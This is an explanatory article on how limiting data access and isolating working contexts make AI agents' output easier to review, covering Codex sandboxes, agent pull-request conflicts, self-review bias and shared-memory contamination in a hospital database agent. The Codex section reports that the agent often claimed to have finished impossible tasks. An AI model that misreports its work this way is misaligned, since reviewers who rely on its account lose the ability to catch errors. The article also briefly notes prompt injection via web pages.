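# How limited data access and separate working contexts make AI agents' work reviewable

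## What a reviewer of an AI agent's work has to check

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as web search, file access or code execution. A person might ask it to write a report on last year's supplier contracts. The model proposes a first step, such as opening a folder. The software around it carries out the step and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer. Companies use agents to write code, query databases, search case law and compile research.

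Someone then has to decide whether to rely on the agent's answer, and this is often the slow part. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* describes an economic model by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu in which AI lowers the cost of producing work but not the cost of judging it, because judging takes human time and experience. For example, AI tools write more code than one person can audit, and the code often ships anyway. The effort needed to check an agent's work depends heavily on how much data the agent could read while it worked and whether material from other tasks could reach it.

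### Working context, memory and shared state

The model produces each step from a single body of text, its working context, which contains the instructions, the files it has opened, tool results, earlier messages and any retrieved memories. Anything in the context can affect the next step, and nothing else can except what the model learned in training. The context grows during the task because the software adds the output of each tool call before the model produces the next step. A contract that the agent opened at step 2 may still be there at step 40, even if it is no longer relevant.

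*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "harness" for the software, configuration and execution logic around the model. The harness controls what goes into the context. It can also save material for later, usually in memory files, which are plain text files on disk that the agent loads automatically at the start of every session. Some of these files apply to everything a user does, and others apply to only one project. An agent's persistent memory is the notes and records it carries from one session to later ones.

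Persistent memory is one kind of shared state, which is anything that one task can write and another can read, such as files, caches and message history. Shared state is often useful. If an agent notes on Monday that the client wants figures in euros, nobody has to repeat this on Thursday. But if it wrongly notes that a supplier is no longer active, Thursday's report may leave that supplier out. This is contamination, which happens when material left over from one task makes another task's result worse. Researchers have measured it in a hospital database agent whose users share one memory.

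### The reviewer's three questions

Suppose the report on supplier contracts arrives, with a finding that spending rose by 8%. A reviewer has three separate things to find out:

- Do the sources support the result?
- Did anything else influence it?
- Does accepting it commit the reviewer to other results?

Checking whether the cited sources support the report is routine work. The reviewer opens the contracts that the report cites, adds up the amounts and compares the total with the report's figure. This is faster with a record of where each piece of information came from and what the agent did to it. The effort grows mainly with the number of cited sources.

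Checking for other influences is harder because the reviewer needs the dependency set, meaning all the inputs and earlier results that influenced the output, cited or not. In the report that leaves out a supplier because of Monday's mistaken note, every figure matches a real contract. The reviewer can confirm every citation and still approve a wrong total, because the error is an omission and the report doesn't mention the note that caused it.

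A reviewer has to check what accepting a piece of work commits them to. If the fourth report in a series takes its exchange rates from the second, accepting the fourth means accepting those rates too, and rejecting the second later means reopening the fourth. Database engineers call the two possible outcomes commit and abort. A system either commits a task's changes, which makes them permanent and visible, or aborts the task and discards them all. Approving each command as the agent works doesn't replace this check, because a series of harmless-looking steps can still end in a report that depends on a bad earlier one.

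### How many sources feed one agent

A reviewer listing the possible influences by hand would have many sources to cover. Li and colleagues studied the harnesses of 12 agent programs, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, and looked for every place from which each harness loads text into the working context. To verify a candidate, they planted a random string in it, ran the program and checked whether the string appeared in the request to the model. They verified 282 sources this way, an average of 23.5 per agent, with a range from 15 to 41.

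| Type of source | Verified, across 12 agents |
| --- | --- |
| Configuration files | 97 |
| Skills (short instruction files for a particular job), sub-agent definitions and third-party components | 79 |
| Memory and instruction files | 68 |
| Information about the environment, such as the date or a directory listing | 38 |

A sub-agent (second row) is an agent that another agent launches to do part of a task, usually in its own working context.

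The average depends on how one counts. Li and colleagues counted the same kind of file as two sources if the harness loads it from both the user's own folder and the project's, which raises the average. They left out text that nobody can edit, such as instructions built into the program, which lowers it. Either way, the average is far higher than a reviewer would guess from watching the agent open three contracts. It also doesn't measure the length of the sources, which may each hold a few words or many pages.

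Vendors often do not clearly disclose which sources an agent's harness loads or the rules for loading them, which makes review harder. A reviewer who studies the list of files the agent chose to open will miss whatever the harness loaded before the agent chose anything. For most present-day agents, then, the reviewer doesn't know whether anything else influenced the work. An alternative to reconstructing the influences afterwards is to limit them beforehand, and computer security has two old ideas about how to restrict them.

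### Least privilege: limiting what the agent can read

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing systems that protect stored information. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires (reproduced in Levchenko, 2017, *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security). The paper recommends this mainly to limit damage, because an accident or error can reach only what the program could reach. It adds that least privilege also helps with review, because if a question comes up about the misuse of a privilege, "the number of programs that must be audited is minimized".

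Bounded data access applies this principle to an agent's reading. It is an enforced limit that lets the agent read only the sources its task needs. An instruction such as "use only these three files" doesn't enforce that limit, because it is only text in the working context, which the model may not follow. A reviewer can rule out the rest of the drive as a source only if the surrounding software blocks access to it.

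On the same page, Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend basing access on permission rather than exclusion, so that the default is no access. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If someone leaves a needed file off a list of permitted files, the agent fails to open it and somebody complains, whereas an agent can read a file mistakenly left off a list of forbidden ones without anyone finding out. They also want the system to check every access to every object, since a reviewer can conclude very little from a limit that covers the file browser but not the search tool.

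### Noninterference: keeping tasks apart

Limiting which files an agent can open doesn't keep out material from other tasks. An agent that can open only three contracts may still start with yesterday's notes in its context. The useful concept here is noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group can see.

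Their formal version is short. A system has states, users, commands that change the state, and an output for each user in each state. Let w be any sequence of commands from any mixture of users, and write view(u, w) for what user u sees after the system has run w. Now delete from w every command that came from group G, and call the shortened sequence w′. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every possible sequence w and every user u in H,

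view(u, w) = view(u, w′).

The second group's screens look exactly as they would if the first group had never used the machine. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of commands that create, write, modify or delete a file F. If those commands do not interfere with user u, they cannot change what u reads from F. If F did not exist at the start, the system will always report to u that it doesn't exist, even after another user creates it.

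This becomes a test for agents if tasks replace users. A reviewer can take the history of ten tasks, delete every step of task 3, and run the rest again. Task 7 should start with the same working context and get the same tool results for the same requests. Comparing the finished reports would be a poor test, because language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two reports can differ even without interference. The definition covers every possible history, so one matching comparison doesn't rule out interference, though a single difference proves that it is possible.

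For review, an isolated working context is one that receives nothing from other tasks except through declared inputs. If task 7 needs the exchange rates from task 2, someone names them as an input, and the reviewer of task 7 knows to look at them. This is less strict than "complete isolation", which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as a system of compartments between which no information or control can flow. Most work can't be separated that completely, since a summary, for example, has to draw on the reports it summarises.

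*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early proposal to build AI along these lines. Drexler was writing about the safety of systems far more capable than people, and he suggested thinking of AI as a collection of services that perform bounded tasks, instead of a single agent with open-ended goals. His standard example is translation, where the task ends once the system has turned the input text into output text. He accepted that the insides of such systems would probably stay opaque, and put the controls at their boundaries. Information that is absent from a system's inputs, in training and in use, will be absent from its outputs. And because digital systems keep memory physically distinct, their builders can separate performing a task from accumulating experience.

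The argument depends on limiting access to data "in training and in use", so it is weaker for current agents, whose models have trained on enormous amounts of public text. A model given access to three contracts can still write a sentence about a supplier based on an imperfectly recalled news story. Drexler allowed for such broad knowledge and thought a good translator would need it. Limiting access therefore narrows the possible influences on the work to the permitted files and the model's training, and the reviewer has to catch any claim with no basis in the files when checking for support.

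### Ten reports from a drive of 400 files

In a made-up example, an agent writes ten reports in sequence. Each report needs 3 files from a drive that holds 400, and the finished reports go to a folder the agent cannot read. The table lists everything that could have influenced the tenth report, apart from the instructions and the harness's own material.

| | Context carries over between reports | Fresh context for each report |
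| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent can open all 400 files** | 400 files and 9 earlier reports | 400 files |
| **Agent can open only the current report's 3 files** | up to 30 files and 9 earlier reports | 3 files |

With both restrictions, the reviewer can check everything the agent could have taken from the drive by reading 3 files per report, which is 30 readings for the whole series. Without either restriction, the reviewer would have to rule out 4,000 combinations of a report and a file, and no reviewer will do that. In practice, people check the cited files and hope the agent didn't use any others.

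A log of the files the agent opened is a partial substitute for limiting access. If the log is complete, it may cut 400 candidate files down to a dozen. But a single keyword search can put lines from fifty files into the context, and if the context carries over between reports, the log for report 10 has to include everything from the previous nine. Limiting access, however, requires someone to choose the three files. If that person overlooks a fourth contract that matters, the agent can't find it, though an agent with access to the whole drive might have.

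Suppose each of the 10 reports independently has a 5% chance of containing an error of its own. With isolation, an error stays in the report where it arose, so the expected number of reports to redo is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

Without isolation, each report may have drawn on every earlier one, so report j is in doubt if any of reports 1 to j contains an error of its own. If each report independently has a 5% chance of such an error, the chance that report j is in doubt is 1 − 0.95^j. That is 5% for the first report, 23% for the fifth and 40% for the tenth. On average, about 2.4 of the ten reports are in doubt, nearly five times the 0.5 expected with isolation.

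The 2.4 is the number of reports in doubt, meaning those that need another look. The number that turn out to be wrong may be much smaller. If report 3 contains an error, report 8 may have used the faulty figure, used some other part of report 3, or ignored report 3 entirely, and the reviewer cannot tell which without opening report 8 again.

The number of reports in doubt also varies widely around these averages. In about 60% of such series, no report contains an error and nothing needs reopening under either arrangement. In the other 40%, an average of 1.25 reports contain an error of their own, while about 5.9 are in doubt if the context carries over. The gap widens in longer series. With twenty reports, the average across all series doubles to 1.0 with separate contexts and rises from 2.4 to about 7.8 when the context carries over.

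### Errors that separate tasks have in common

The calculation assumed that errors arise independently, but isolating the agents does not ensure this. Ten agents that never communicate may still run on the same model and all misread the same kind of clause.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models, run in teams of 2 to 30 copies, before the copies communicated. On any given question, two copies' deviations from their model's usual answer were practically uncorrelated, as one would expect from separate contexts. But the usual answer was also inaccurate, and this shared error made up a median of 91% of the variance across questions. By the standard formula for correlated estimates, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)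 with N = 30 and ρ = 0.906, thirty answers carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. Averaging a team of thirty reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. When the copies debated for three rounds, the spread of their answers shrank by 93%, but the shared error did not change.

These were fairly small models doing very short tasks with no documents to consult, so the 91% should not be applied to reports on contracts. The direction of the result is better supported, because it also appears across different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, where chance would give a third. More accurate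 models had more similar errors. The overlap looks even stronger in law, where *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 87% agreement among failing models. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

Agreement between isolated reports is weak confirmation, and a second model can take over only some of the checking, because models can share errors. When Kim and colleagues had one model grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it made the same mistake.

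In the extreme case where every error is common to all ten reports, one series in twenty is wrong throughout and the rest have no errors. The average number of wrong reports is still 0.5, but the number in doubt without isolation also drops to 0.5, because an error already in every report cannot spread further. The advantage of isolation, 0.5 against 2.4, therefore comes entirely from errors specific to one task.

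Errors shared across reports are easier to deal with when they come from a faulty source than from a weakness in the model. If a price list on the drive is out of date, every report that used it is wrong, however well the software kept the tasks apart. But because each report drew on only three files, the reviewer can look up which ones had the price list and recheck only those. The reviewer can't look up which reports a weakness in the model affected. If the model misread a clause in report 3, the reviewer needs some reason to think it read the clauses in the other nine correctly before leaving them unchecked.

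## A coding agent that starts each task from a clean copy: OpenAI's Codex

Programmers reviewed each other's changes separately long before AI agents existed. A project keeps its code in a repository, which stores the files and their earlier versions. Anyone who wants to change the code edits a copy, then opens a pull request asking the project to accept the change. The pull request includes a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. Codex, a coding agent that OpenAI launched in May 2025, applies the same separation to the whole working environment. Each task starts from a new copy of the repository, in an environment that no other task can access.

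### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a bug in how a program reads dates. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) and OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) describe how the task ran at launch:

1. OpenAI's servers create a temporary container, a sealed-off environment with its own files, and copy the repository into it. The container is a sandbox, meaning that the software around it limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach.
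2. A setup script, which the user configures, installs the other software that the project needs. The container has internet access during this step.
3. The internet connection goes off and the model starts work.
4. The agent reads and edits files and runs commands, including the project's tests. This typically takes between 1 and 30 minutes.
5. The agent saves its changes inside the container and writes a summary, with citations to lines in files and to the terminal logs, which record what each command printed.
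6. The user gets the diff and a log of the agent's actions. They can ask for revisions, turn the diff into a pull request, or copy it to their own computer.

If the user does nothing at step 6, the project stays as it was. The save in step 5 is called a "commit" in Git, the program most projects use to manage versions, but this commit affects only the copy. The change becomes permanent for everyone else when the diff is accepted into the project.

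OpenAI also published the model's standing instructions. These require the model to cite terminal output for statements about tests and forbid it to cite diffs or comments from earlier pull requests. A reviewer who follows a citation should therefore find a file or log from the current task. Users can add instructions in text files named AGENTS.md, for example to say which tests the agent must run. These files can sit anywhere in the container, including outside the repository, so they can influence a change without appearing in the diff.

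### What the clean copy settles

When Codex launched, a reviewer could list everything that might have influenced a change: the repository, the installed software, the user's request and settings, any AGENTS.md files, and the model's training. Other tasks could not influence it. If ten tasks ran at once and one went wrong, its files and messages could not reach the other nine.

Codex isolates each task but doesn't narrow the agent's access within it. The agent can read the entire repository even if the bug involves only two files. A repository's history can also hold more than the current code, which causes problems in benchmarks (see "Benchmark runs in which the agent could reach the answers"). The setup step is also not perfectly repeatable. If the script asks for the newest version of a package, two tasks that start on different days may run on different software.

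On 3 June 2025, OpenAI began letting users give Codex internet access while it works. With that option on, any web page the agent opens can influence the change, and the reviewer has to check the log to see which pages it opened. A page may also contain a prompt injection, which is text that the model wrongly treats as instructions. In any agent of this kind, saved environments or memory would also carry state from one task to the next.

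The diff shows every line that accepting the change would add to or remove from the code, including edits that the agent's summary doesn't mention. It doesn't show effects outside the code, such as a deleted database record, but the agent can't cause those with the internet off. The section "A system that holds back an agent's changes until the whole task is checked: Cordon" covers agents that can cause such effects.

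The agent's own account is weak evidence that its change is correct. In early testing, OpenAI found that Codex often claimed to have finished tasks that were extremely hard or impossible, such as editing code that didn't exist. After further training, it correctly said it couldn't complete the task in 85% of artificial test cases, up from 15%, but it still failed to say so in about one in seven. The terminal logs are better evidence because the commands produce them, though a passing test only covers what it checks. At launch, OpenAI advised users to manually review all of the agent's code before using it.

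### When two acceptable changes clash

Separate containers keep tasks apart while the agents work. But all the accepted changes end up in one program, where they can interfere with each other for the first time. Here is a made-up online shop that calculates shipping costs, with two tasks that start from the same version:

```python
# The starting version
def shipping(weight):          # pricing.py, weight in kilograms
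    return 5 + 2 * weight

def total(order):              # checkout.py
    return order.price + shipping(order.kg)

# Change A: shipping() takes grams, and checkout.py is adjusted
def shipping(weight):          # weight in grams
    return 5 + 0.002 * weight

def total(order):
    return order.price + shipping(order.kg * 1000)

# Change B: a new file, returns.py
def refund(order):
    return order.price - shipping(order.kg)
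```

Each change works on its own. With only change B, a customer who returns a €50 order weighing 3 kg gets back €39, which is €50 minus €11 for shipping. With both changes, `refund` passes 3 to a function that now expects grams, so shipping comes to €5.01 and the customer gets €44.99. Git combines the two changes without a warning because no file appears in both diffs.

Git does detect conflicting edits to the same text. If a third task had raised the fixed charge from 5 to 6, it would have edited the same line as change A, and Git would have reported a merge conflict and stopped the merge until someone chose between the two versions. Resolving the conflict takes time, but someone learns that the changes clash.

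The project can catch the refund error by rerunning its tests after combining the changes, if one of the tests checks for €39. A test that replaces `shipping` with a fixed number, a common shortcut, would still pass. Checking every pair of changes in advance soon becomes impractical, since 10 open changes make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Most projects would do better to accept changes one at a time and test each against the latest version. Ten changes then need ten test runs, and a failure at the seventh doesn't by itself require rechecking the first six.

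Isolation also ends at acceptance because the next task's clean copy includes every change the project has accepted so far. If change A had a mistake, later agents would read the faulty code and build on it, much like the reports in the previous section that took figures from earlier ones. Undoing a change after acceptance can therefore take much more work than rejecting it beforehand.

### Agents' pull requests in public projects

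*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) measured how often coding agents' changes cause merge conflicts. The study started from 932,791 public pull requests by five agents, including Codex, and kept the 142,652 that were still open or had closed without evidence of a merge. It could recreate the merge in Git for 107,026 of these, and 27.67% produced a conflict. The rate was about 32% for Codex, which supplied over two thirds of the sample, and about 15% for GitHub's Copilot.

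The rate for all agent pull requests is probably lower, because the sample excludes merged requests and includes open ones that may have sat untouched while the rest of the project changed. Merged requests were left out because Git doesn't record conflicts that someone has resolved. No comparable figure exists for human programmers. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an older study of 2,731 Java projects in which nearly 20% of merges needed manual work, but that study counted merges, not unmerged requests. Because Ogenrwot and Businge merged each request into the project's own code, the conflicts could come from anyone's earlier change, not just another agent's. The rate also doesn't include clashes in behaviour, such as the refund error.

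About 10% of the smallest pull requests, with a median of 2 changed lines, conflicted. The rate rose to nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines and levelled off at about a third for larger requests. Giving agents very small tasks therefore helps a user who wants separately reviewable changes, but cutting a 150-line change down to 50 lines helps little.

Acceptance rates are harder to establish. *AgenticFlict* filtered out about 85% of the original pull requests, most of which had presumably merged. This is a rough inference, and many of those merges were probably people accepting their own agents' work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's but that projects accept them less often.

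A change can be accepted without being reviewed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 agent pull requests in popular repositories. Agents wrote 72% of the review comments. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged pull requests made by a person together with an AI tool got no review or comment from anyone else. People can read a diff without leaving a comment, so these figures overstate the lack of attention by an unknown amount.

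Evidence is mixed on whether AI-written code gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI and finds that human review was less common for AI-written pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the figures by contributor. This suggests that much of the gap comes from who submits the changes, perhaps a few prolific people whose work gets little review in general.

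### Should the reviewing model start fresh too?

Many teams now use a language model to review code, often the same model that wrote it. If a clean start helps a model write code, it may also help it review code. A model that reviews its work in the session that produced it still has all its earlier reasoning in its context, including any reasoning that led to a mistake.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems with tests that decide whether a fix works. Models wrote a fix and rated its correctness from 0 to 10. The researchers scored these ratings by AUROC, which measures how often a fix that passed the tests got a higher rating than one that failed, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect rater scores 1. AUROC was 0.99 when the model saw the fix in a new context, 0.92 when it rated the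 fix in a later turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in a single response.

The lower scores came mainly from inflated ratings for incorrect fixes, the ones a reviewer needs to catch. When a different model did the rating, the conversation format made no difference. In a related test on insecure code, telling a model in a new context that it had written the code also changed little. So the conversation itself seems to matter more than a label saying who wrote the code. The tasks were short and the model wrote each fix in one step, so results could differ in a long agent session.

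*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also supports this. It reports a 41.4% "blind spot" for Claude Sonnet 4. The term refers to errors that a model leaves in its own output but corrects when they come from an outside source.

The benefit of a fresh session is less clear for finding a particular error, which is harder than giving a score. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of work (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them under four conditions.

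| What the reviewing model had before it | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh session, the work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, the work and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

F1 combines the other two columns into one score. The fresh session scored clearly higher than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004), but not clearly higher than a single review in that session (p = 0.26). Compared with the single review, it found slightly fewer of the planted errors but raised fewer false alarms.

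The first version of Song's paper claimed a broader advantage, but it tested only the first of three runs, the only one in which the fresh session came first. When Song rechecked the records, he couldn't confirm that the text of one later run of original-session reviews was the model's own output, so he excluded that run. With it included, the fresh session would have significantly beaten all three alternatives on average. Language is another problem with the experiment, because the artifacts and the original-session reviews were in Korean, while the fresh sessions wrote in English. The study has a single author, covers one model, and has not been peer reviewed.

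These studies support using a fresh session, mostly because it takes almost no extra effort and seems unlikely to hurt. They don't support treating it as a strong check, since even the best condition in Song's experiment missed nearly three quarters of the planted errors.

In the follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one fresh review by the original model plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the same planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. But the pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining two models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than the original one. This fits the earlier finding that different models share many errors.

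### What a fresh reviewer should still see

A reviewing agent that starts fresh can still be given more than the diff. In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave reviewing agents the record of how the coding agent had worked, much like the log that Codex shows its users. They collected 339 solutions to 113 programming tasks and 882 reference comments describing problems in the solutions. Reviewers identified 23.0% of those problems with only the diff and the repository, and 25.9% when they also had the full record. They identified 30.4% when they first turned the record into a list of specific questions, each linked to its evidence.

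The record helped a reviewing agent catch a mistake in an extension to cattrs, a Python library for converting data. The agent writing the extension had stated during the task that its new code would still apply users' custom conversion rules. The reviewing agent tested that statement and found that the new code skipped those rules. The diff alone would not have shown that this assumption was worth testing.

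Simply giving reviewers the full record helped in only four of six combinations of coding model and review tool, and reviewers opened only about 10% of the text. A plain transcript of the messages, without the commands and their output, did better at 29.0%. A long log is apparently of little use to a reviewer who doesn't know where to look, and this probably applies to people too.

The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. First, the diff-only reviewers didn't get the task description, which the others could read in the record, so part of the improvement may come from knowing what the user had asked for. Second, a language model wrote the reference comments by comparing each solution with a hidden correct one. When Luo and colleagues tried a similar method on 100 human-reviewed pull requests, it reproduced about 81% of the human comments, but this doesn't show that people would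 have raised all the other comments it produced.

Song's results seem to conflict with this, since his fresh reviewers, if anything, did worse when they also saw the original request. The tasks and scoring differ too much to say why. The safest conclusion is that the reviewer should start in a new session and treat the coding agent's notes as claims to test, as the reviewer of the cattrs change did.

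### Review load at one company

Someone has to read every change, even if each arrives in its own pull request. A study by He and colleagues followed a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers mainly used Cursor and Claude Code, not Codex, but their changes also reached reviewers as pull requests.

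Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. (This figure uses the 564 developers with at least three active months.) He and colleagues attribute less than that to AI itself. Their main estimate is 1.46 times, because some of the rise also occurred among developers whose AI use hadn't changed, and nobody assigned the tools at random. For the reviewers the cause hardly matters, since they faced the full increase:

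| | Before | April 2026 or end of period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests without human review also grew more than the percentages suggest, because the total is much larger. If the 89% holds for the same early-2025 baseline, 11 of every 100 pull requests the company used to produce had no human review. The company now produces 310 for every 100 it produced then, and about 99 of those 310 have no human review, nine times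 as many.

Human review became less common for pull requests both with and without an AI label. As in the comparison of 224 organisations, this doesn't look like special leniency towards AI. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer from first review to merge.

The share of the company's pull requests that undo earlier ones stayed flat or fell slightly, so it showed no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and slower damage to the code. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools, so other firms may see a smaller rise in output.

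Separate pull requests make a change easier to reject, but they don't reduce how much reviewers have to read. If a careful review takes 20 minutes, 44 changes take almost 15 hours, compared with 7 hours for 21. The median pull request at this company also grew from 35 to 61 lines, so 20 minutes may no longer be enough.

He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. Separate changes make such a rule possible, since a team can send anything that touches payments to a person and leave minor fixes to automated checks. But the rule must account for how changes combine. In the shop example, a person might carefully review the new shipping function while an automated reviewer approves the small file for returns. Both could judge their own diff correctly, and the shop would still pay out the wrong refunds.

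## A hospital database agent whose users share one memory

At launch, Codex carried nothing over from one coding task to another. Many other agents keep records of finished work to reuse later, and an organisation may let all its staff share one agent with one memory. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how sharing a memory can go wrong even when every user is honest and every request is reasonable.

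In the paper's opening example, three users query a hospital database through the same agent. The first asks it to count last year's patients and gets 0, which is correct for the calendar year. The second asks the same question but specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months, and correctly gets 2. The agent stores this exchange. When the third user repeats the first user's question, the agent answers 2. The third user meant the calendar year and cannot tell that the agent used someone else's definition.

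### How an old answer reaches a new user

The agent, EHRAgent, answers questions by writing code that queries patient records. For each past task, it stores the question, the background knowledge it used, and the code. When a new question arrives, the software finds the four most similar past tasks and puts them in the working context as worked examples.

Yang and colleagues describe this with a write operation W and a read operation R. Let S be the shared state before user u makes request x. The agent gives answer y and takes actions a, and the software then updates the state:

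S⁺ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

When another user v later asks question q, the software retrieves R(S⁺, v, q) and the agent f works from it. To find out whether the earlier exchange did any harm, the researchers run the later question twice, once without the stored exchange and once with it:

f(v, q, R(S, v, q)) and f(v, q, R(S⁺, v, q))

Contamination has occurred if the stored exchange made the result worse. Unlike the noninterference test in the first section, this test allows helpful effects, since they are the reason for having a memory.

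To limit chance differences between answers, the researchers used the model's most repeatable setting, ran each pair of tasks three times, and kept a later task only if the agent completed it correctly without the earlier exchange.

### Three types of contamination

The study sorts contamination by what carries over from the earlier user:

- **Semantic:** the meaning of a term. One user asks the agent to treat microbiology cultures as lab tests, and a later user's list of the five most frequent lab tests includes them.
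- **Transformation:** a way of processing or presenting results. One user wants only "zero" or "nonzero" for a dashboard, and a later user who asks how many hospital visits a patient made gets "nonzero" instead of 1.
- **Procedural:** a method. One user counts each medical procedure once per patient, and a later user who wants the total number of procedures gets a ranking based on patients.

The researchers tested EHRAgent on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU. They also tested an agent that posts messages and summarises articles in a simulated Slack workspace. The shared state in that workspace is the whole conversation history, which the agent sees no matter who is using it. The table shows the proportion of later runs that the earlier exchange made worse.

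| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic | 59.3% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Transformation | 68.9% | 66.7% | 20.0% |
| Procedural | 44.4% | 63.6% | 66.7% |
| Overall | 59.6% | 70.7% | 57.4% |

The differences between types are less certain than the overall rates because most of the individual figures come from only three or four earlier requests, each paired with at most three later tasks. The Slack figures also measure something slightly different. The researchers checked the hospital answers against known correct ones, but on Slack a language model judged whether the agent had followed the earlier user's convention.

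On eICU, 98% of the contaminated runs gave a wrong answer and 2% gave none. On MIMIC-III, 41% gave no answer. A user would notice a missing answer, but a wrong count looks like any other count. Rerunning the agent's code wouldn't expose the error, because the code runs and correctly counts what the earlier user wanted. A reviewer would have to compare the code with the question line by line, or know which stored records the agent had read.

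### Cleaning records before the agent stores them

An obvious remedy is to remove one user's conventions before anyone else can inherit them. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each exchange before storage. It kept the core question and the steps needed to answer it, and removed personal preferences, formatting requests and local definitions. If it couldn't separate the two, the system stored nothing. These are the contamination rates with cleaning:

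| Type | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic | 28% | 63% | 0% |
| Transformation | 47% | 7% | 7% |
| Procedural | 41% | 50% | 7% |
| Overall (before cleaning) | 41% (60%) | 33% (71%) | 6% (57%) |

Cleaning works well on Slack because the conventions exist only as text. A hospital record also contains code, which cleaning leaves largely unchanged. If the code counts distinct patients, it still does so after cleaning removes the sentence that requested this. The cleaned record is arguably harder to review than the original because it no longer shows why the code counts that way.

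Some conventions would be easier to remove from code than others. Rounding is usually a single function call, and a changed definition may be one condition in the query. A method can shape the whole program, including the order in which it combines tables, so there is no single line to delete. This fits the procedural rates, which fell only from 44% to 41% on MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% on eICU. The researchers think MIMIC-III did worse overall because the agent copies stored code more often for complicated queries, and over half of MIMIC-III's queries join three or more tables. That is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

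One of the paper's examples seems to show a different problem. A user asked for only the size of the change between two measurements of a patient's respiration. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. Cleaning removed the user's preference but kept the code, and a later user who asked for the ordinary change got 26 instead of −1. But if the change was −1, its size was 1, so the code was apparently wrong for the first user too, and removing preferences from the memory could not have fixed it.

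The results may also overstate how well the cleaning works. Its instructions list rounding, month-only dates, counting unique items and zero-or-nonzero answers for removal, and these closely match the conventions that the researchers planted. Conventions that nobody anticipated would probably get through more often. The study doesn't report how much useful material the cleaning removed.

Yang and colleagues suggest labelling each record with its user, task and scope, rechecking it before using it for another user's task, or writing new code from the cleaned question. They tested none of these. The agent could also keep a result out of memory until someone has accepted it, as the next section describes for changes in general. That would stop some mistakes, but not the error about last year's patients, because the second user had no reason to reject an answer that was correct for them.

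### Why these are not everyday error rates

Contamination happens in practice only if someone stores a convention that doesn't suit everyone, the software retrieves it for a later question, and the agent applies it wrongly. The study mostly measures the last step. The researchers wrote all 34 conventions by hand and chose later tasks that were related to them. In the hospital tests, the software retrieved four of the five records in memory, so the relevant one was almost certain to be among them. With thousands of records, it would often retrieve others instead.

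Suppose that one question in fifty, a made-up figure, retrieves an unsuitable convention. At the hospital rates of about 60% and 71%, between 1.2% and 1.4% of all questions would then be answered wrongly or not at all. Nobody has published the real figure for EHRAgent, and it would vary with how often colleagues ask similar questions but mean different things.

All the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model might notice that a stored example doesn't fit, and more recent experiments give some idea of how much this helps.

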